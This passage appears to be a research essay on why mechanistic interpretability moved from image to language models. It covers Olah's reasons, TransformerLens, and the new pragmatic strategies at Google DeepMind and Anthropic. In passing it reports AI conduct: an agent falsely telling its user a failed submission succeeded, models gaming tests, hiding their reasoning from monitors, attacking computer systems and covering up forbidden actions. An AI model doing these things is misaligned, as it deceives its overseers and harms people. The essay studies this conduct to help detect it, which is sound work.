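For alignment, the more important difficulty is telling an honest mistake from a lie. Suppose an agent submits a form, the screen displays an error message, and the agent tells its user that the submission succeeded. If the language model never registered the message, the agent needs better vision. If it registered the message and reported success anyway, the problem is much more serious. The agent's report is the same in both cases, but a probe for "the screen shows an error", trained on the language model's activations at the image patches and in later layers, could help tell them apart. The information might still be present without the model having used it, as in the six models that ignored changes their encoders had picked up, so researchers would also need to edit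 the activations and see whether the report changed.

Only this version of Joseph's claim holds up. Auditing an agent that works from screenshots requires knowing what it saw and whether that affected what it did, and we can't assume that tools tested only on text will show either. This requires studying the encoder, the projector and the language model together. Studying CLIP or DINOv2 separately can help, since many multimodal models contain such encoders and their quirks affect what text tools can reveal. These agents don't contain InceptionV1 or ResNet-50, so the arrival of AI systems that see gives alignment researchers no new reason to study those two models.

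## How were research priorities actually set?

Joseph, her critics and Google DeepMind all made their arguments after mechanistic interpretability had moved to language models, so those arguments can't have caused the move, though they help in judging whether it was wise. Several of the people who made the early decisions have described their reasons. Their circumstances matter too, because a researcher who changes employer, colleagues and models at the same time may not know which change redirected the research.

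### Why images came first

Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the field's early period, from 2014 to 2020, focused on vision models. Amodei runs Anthropic and previously worked at Google and OpenAI. He credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to explain all of a network's parts, which Olah began at Google and continued at OpenAI.

Olah described his motives in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He thought researchers could easily fool themselves about neural networks, so he wanted to start with pieces small enough to reduce to arithmetic and logic. He also wanted to persuade skeptics. A colleague he respected had once told him that all interpretability research was bullshit. Olah hoped a few solid results would show that people could understand a network at all and that the work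 deserved society's investment.

These are reasons to study any small model, including a small language model. Olah also mentioned an advantage that image classifiers have over brains. A convolutional network reuses each neuron across the picture, so it may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network, few enough for a person to look at each one, as his team did for some vision models. Transformers also reuse their neurons at every token, so this isn't much of a reason to prefer images to text.

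His circumstances gave him much clearer reasons to study images. He spent four years at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, building tools to visualize networks, and InceptionV1 was a Google model. In 2015 he was second author of the announcement of DeepDream, a program that exaggerated the patterns an image network detected and produced surreal pictures that spread widely online. He later helped found Distill, a journal that could publish interactive graphics, where most of his papers appeared. Image classifiers were also among the most impressive neural networks of the time, while language models could not yet write a convincing page, so he probably had no equally attractive alternative.

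Olah defended pictures as scientific evidence, but his reasons apply to any network. A few summary numbers can hide the structure of data. For example, several sets of points can have the same average and spread but form different shapes. He compared his work to looking at cells through a microscope for the first time.

By the time he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, his image research had begun to involve language. In CLIP, he and his colleagues found a neuron that responded to the color yellow, to the word "yellow" written in a picture, and to written words for yellow things, such as "lemon".

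### The move to language

Amodei says Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company and, "crucially", "focused it on LLM's". He doesn't compare this with continuing to work on images. He also wrote the essay four years after the decision, so statements from 2021 are better evidence of what the founders were thinking.

Olah and others made one such statement at the opening of the framework for transformer circuits they published that year. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes it in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They wrote that language models were coming into broad use and that, as the models grew, they could behave in more unexpected and sometimes harmful ways. Developers and users were still discovering new abilities in some models years after training. Olah and his co-authors hoped that reverse-engineering could explain such problems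 and perhaps help researchers anticipate those of models not yet built.

Olah's main argument in the interview was similar. He considered ever larger models basically inevitable and probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future. He also thought they differed in kind from small ones. Some of the largest language models answered questions wrongly even though other tests showed they had learned the right answers. A model's average performance improved smoothly with size, but particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, could appear suddenly. Researchers who studied only small models might therefore miss what mattered most.

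This argument is about size, and it led Olah to language because the largest networks of 2021 processed text. If they had been image generators, the same reasoning would have kept him working on images. He also used it to answer an objection he took seriously, that a safety company training large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. He replied that if something dangerous is coming anyway, safety researchers should work on it directly.

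Olah had little evidence at that point that his methods would transfer. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether they would extend from images to language, Olah said this was hard to answer before anyone had really tried. He had switched to language models very recently and called himself an amateur in that area. He and his colleagues had reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits, which had seemed "quite easy", and he saw no fundamental reason the approach should fail. The main new difficulty was attention heads, which have no counterpart in convolutional networks.

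Amodei recalls that the team quickly found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, along with some neurons that each represented a single concept. But most neurons were what he calls an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and ideas, which held up progress until the team began using sparse autoencoders.

Olah came closest to ranking image models against language models near the end of the technical discussion, when he said that a researcher who looked carefully could discover something new in almost any network. He thought progress on language models was perhaps among the more valuable directions, along with finding recurring patterns in circuits and larger structures in networks. He also wanted the field to pursue many different research programs, in case his own failed.

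Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, addressed the choice between image and language models in a list of open problems he published around the beginning of 2023. He said he was not an expert on image models, but guessed that additional effort should go to language. He still advised readers to follow their curiosity, even if it led them to images.

### The people who came later

Rob Wiblin writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Most of today's researchers therefore joined after the founders had moved on from image models, so they never made that switch themselves. What these newcomers found when they arrived explains more about what most of the field works on than Olah's reasons for switching do.

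New researchers found software made for language models. Nanda wrote the standard library, TransformerLens, for models built like GPT-2. It lets a researcher record or replace the activations at almost any point in such a model with a few lines of code. Joseph didn't announce Prisma, a similar library for vision transformers, until 2024. Until then, a student who chose GPT-2 could skip building tools. The resulting paper would then give the next student a method to copy and a result to beat. Repeated often enough, this turns a small head start for language into a large one, even if nobody again compares the merits of studying images and language.

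Mentors had a similar influence. Nanda has supervised about 50 junior researchers, many of them through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced supervisors. Google DeepMind describes three MATS projects, all about language models, as examples of good research. One prevented a model from learning an unwanted cue during further training, another examined what a model gains when it learns to reason at length, and the third found features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

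But these mentors didn't exclude image work. Constantin Venhoff, one of the two students on the reasoning project, also led the study that traced image vectors through Gemma's layers, with Joseph and Nanda among his co-authors. He also contributed to the defense of CLIP against misleading words. Both studies concern image encoders that developers build into larger systems, so even here the researchers weren't studying image classifiers for their own sake.

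Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind favored interpretability research on language models because they develop these models, and only their own staff have full access to the most advanced ones. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries that will pay for explanations of a model's decisions. He notes that the law requires such explanations in mortgage lending. Even a complete explanation of an image model such as ResNet-50 would do little for that plan.

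There is less evidence about funding. The funders listed in Prisma's acknowledgements are mostly academic and Canadian public bodies. This is consistent with universities supporting image work while AI companies paid for research on language, but it is only one project. Olah, whose own work had just moved to language, also wrote the interpretability section of a 2021 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety.

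In the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement of its new strategy, a researcher who had long been skeptical of mechanistic interpretability blamed its dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. The only evidence the commenter gave was the approach's long popularity and Olah's friendships with influential people. The complaint was about mechanistic interpretability as a whole, including the work on images. But if newcomers mostly followed Olah, they would have followed him from images to language whether or not they found his reasons convincing.

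It is hard to say how much each of these influences mattered. Wiblin's figure of hundreds of researchers doesn't separate those who study images from those who study language. In discussing an objection to its strategy, Google DeepMind's team says it can't tell whether too many people are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

### Google DeepMind changes its goal

Olah and his colleagues still hoped to reverse-engineer models after they moved from studying image models to language models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up that hope, though it would continue to study language models. It would now look for the problems that most need solving before artificial general intelligence arrives, and work on those that suited its skills. The team calls this approach "pragmatic interpretability".

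Part of the reason was disappointment that neither the team nor anyone else had come close to a complete account of a network. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one component of a model, others often compensated, which hid what the first had been doing. Agents made the task even harder because their behavior depends on random sampling, long chains of reasoning and repeated use of tools.

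AI progress had also created new research opportunities, because models had begun to recognize when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in their tasks, and researchers had become better at planting flaws for others to find.

The team now connects each project to a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would make advanced AI safer, and a *proxy task*, which measures progress toward that goal on current models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task can be an auditing game. A researcher who starts a project out of curiosity has about two weeks before they have to look for a proxy task. The result should also be about the model's behavior. Finding a feature that seems to represent test awareness counts for less than showing that changing the model's activations makes the model misbehave more often.

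The announcement doesn't discuss image models, but its standards would rule out much of the work on them. It recommends starting with reasoning models, real cases of deception, or the question of whether models have goals. In a companion post, the first use Google DeepMind lists for interpretability is explaining why a model took a harmful action. Image classifiers don't take actions. The team also says that most discoveries about models very different from future systems have little direct use, and that such projects mainly show which methods work. By that standard, a study of how a vision transformer recognizes wheels would have to show that its method outperforms simpler ones at a task that matters.

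Some image research could meet this standard. The trojan benchmark that Stephen Casper and others built for image classifiers is close to what Google DeepMind means by a proxy task, since it tests whether a tool helps people name the hidden trigger. The DeepMind team names Casper among those who argued for a pragmatic approach before it did. A study of whether an agent noticed an error message in a screenshot would have an even clearer connection to safety. The standard disfavors image classifiers because of what they can do, but it would allow research on images wherever it solves a safety problem.

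Google DeepMind denies that it changed course to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. It also says that it considers its access to leading models, their training data and large amounts of computing power when choosing projects. Google's products can therefore shape the research without any manager interfering. This approach is sensible for the team, but a university group with different resources could reason the same way and choose different models.

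### Anthropic shortens its horizon

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly worked on a long-term program to break models into understandable components and explain how these produce behavior. Over the previous year, it had turned toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to develop higher-level descriptions of what models are thinking, without always starting from the smallest parts.

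Lindsey points to reasoning that models don't write down, which makes them harder to monitor, and to cases where models attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to find out why the models did this and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

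An image classifier can't be the subject of such an investigation, but an image encoder could be if it were part of an agent that misread a screenshot. Timing is also a problem, since lessons from InceptionV1 took years to reach language research.

Anthropic needs to know why Claude attacked someone because such behavior is dangerous and because the company sells Claude. Both motives would lead to the same research, so the safety reasons can't be separated from the company's interests in this case.

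Both teams have also lowered the priority of ambitious work on language models. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. Spending years mapping every circuit in a language model like Pythia is therefore open to much the same objection as doing so in an image model like InceptionV1. Anyone who defends the work on Pythia as basic science needs a further reason to dismiss the work on InceptionV1.

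### A return to InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, one of the original circuits researchers, has gone back to image models and concluded that the field misread them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports on the many months he spent studying neurons in image and language models for Goodfire. He offers his conclusions as a working hypothesis.

The original evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. The team published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other example from anyone.

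He also reexamined InceptionV1's last layer, where the team had found almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the network's size and training data the same but improved its architecture with changes that designers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he says, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. He saw no sign that the smaller networks were using one neuron for unrelated things to save space.

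Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata reports similar clarity in large language models. In 2023, an Anthropic study of a small language model scored the typical neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. A second Goodfire study, which testingthewaters summarizes, found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its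 prediction error by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

There are reasons to be cautious about the image results. "Easy to interpret" is a judgment, and in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests with people, newer designs did no better than InceptionV1. Cammarata's comparison is cleaner in one respect, because he held size and training data constant. His account challenges the claim that InceptionV1 uses superposition the way tiny artificial networks do, but it doesn't challenge the evidence for superposition in those networks.

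If he is right, leaving image models did some harm. Researchers based a research program for language models partly on one circuit, then stopped studying the network where they could most easily have checked it. A few more months on InceptionV1 might have exposed the mistake, although Cammarata credits better tools and says watching neurons develop during training is much easier now. The harm may also be smaller than it looks, because the confusing neurons in language models would probably have led Anthropic to sparse autoencoders anyway.

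### Did researchers follow reasons or tools?

In their accounts, Olah, Amodei and Nanda don't describe any systematic comparison between image and language models before the move. Olah and Nanda had already switched when they gave their opinions. Their reasons may still be true, but people tend to find good reasons for what they are already doing. A memo from 2020 comparing what researchers expected to learn from each option would be much stronger evidence of a reasoned choice.

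Researchers would have moved to language models whether they were following risk, products or software, so the move doesn't show which of these set their priorities. The useful evidence comes from cases where the three would have led to different choices.

The timing supports Olah. He switched in 2021, about two years before Anthropic released Claude to the public, so he was not following an existing product. But Anthropic was already training large language models, which were becoming the most readily available models.

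The choice of language models, however, suggests that researchers often put convenience ahead of risk. Olah's argument implies that they should study the largest and most capable models, but much of the published research used small ones such as GPT-2 small and Pythia, which are free to download and work with standard software. Google DeepMind would hardly have needed to warn about the quirks of tiny language models if the field had consistently chosen models by risk. Small language models can serve as testbeds, but a researcher who chooses GPT-2 small for that reason has accepted that a model can be worth studying without being dangerous, which is also the main argument for using image models.

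Prisma's release could also help show why newcomers avoided image models. If they lacked software tools, the number of image projects should have risen after Prisma appeared, especially among students who were free to choose. If they thought language mattered more, Prisma should have made little difference. Counting student projects by type of model, before and after 2024, would help to separate the two explanations.

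Employers could be compared in the same way. Goodfire makes its money from interpretability rather than from a chatbot, and its researchers have studied image generators, genomic models and InceptionV1 as well as language models. This is what one would expect if employers' products influence what their researchers study, but one company is weak evidence.

The founders seem to have made a reasoned bet that they had barely tested. Most of those who came later probably accepted it as the field's normal way of working, though many may also have agreed with it. A researcher can choose GPT-2 for its good software and still be right that language models matter more.

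### The best case for the move

Olah's forecast was right. Models kept growing, and the AI agents that attacked real computer systems in 2026 were built on large language models. Researchers who had waited for proof that language models would become dangerous would have started several years late.

The lack of a formal comparison is also less of a problem than it sounds, because nobody could have known whether circuits research would work on transformers without trying it. Olah's team learned more about attention heads from a few months of attempts than it could have from another year on InceptionV1. If the attempts had failed, the team could have returned to image models having lost little.

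Another reason to study language models was that few people had yet tried to work upward from their neurons and weights, as Olah's team had done for years with image models. Olah says that much of the existing work on language models began with a linguistic category and looked for signs of it inside the model. Researchers were therefore likely to learn more from the first bottom-up studies of language models than from another study of an image classifier.

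This is a strong case for what a few people did in 2021. It is a weaker case for hundreds of others to do the same, because each additional researcher on a popular topic tends to add less. Google DeepMind also tells researchers to look for neglected topics, though only in settings that are likely to be useful. Language models were the more neglected topic in 2021, but image models are now, which is a reason to study them, at least for questions whose answers would carry over to the AI systems that pose the risk.
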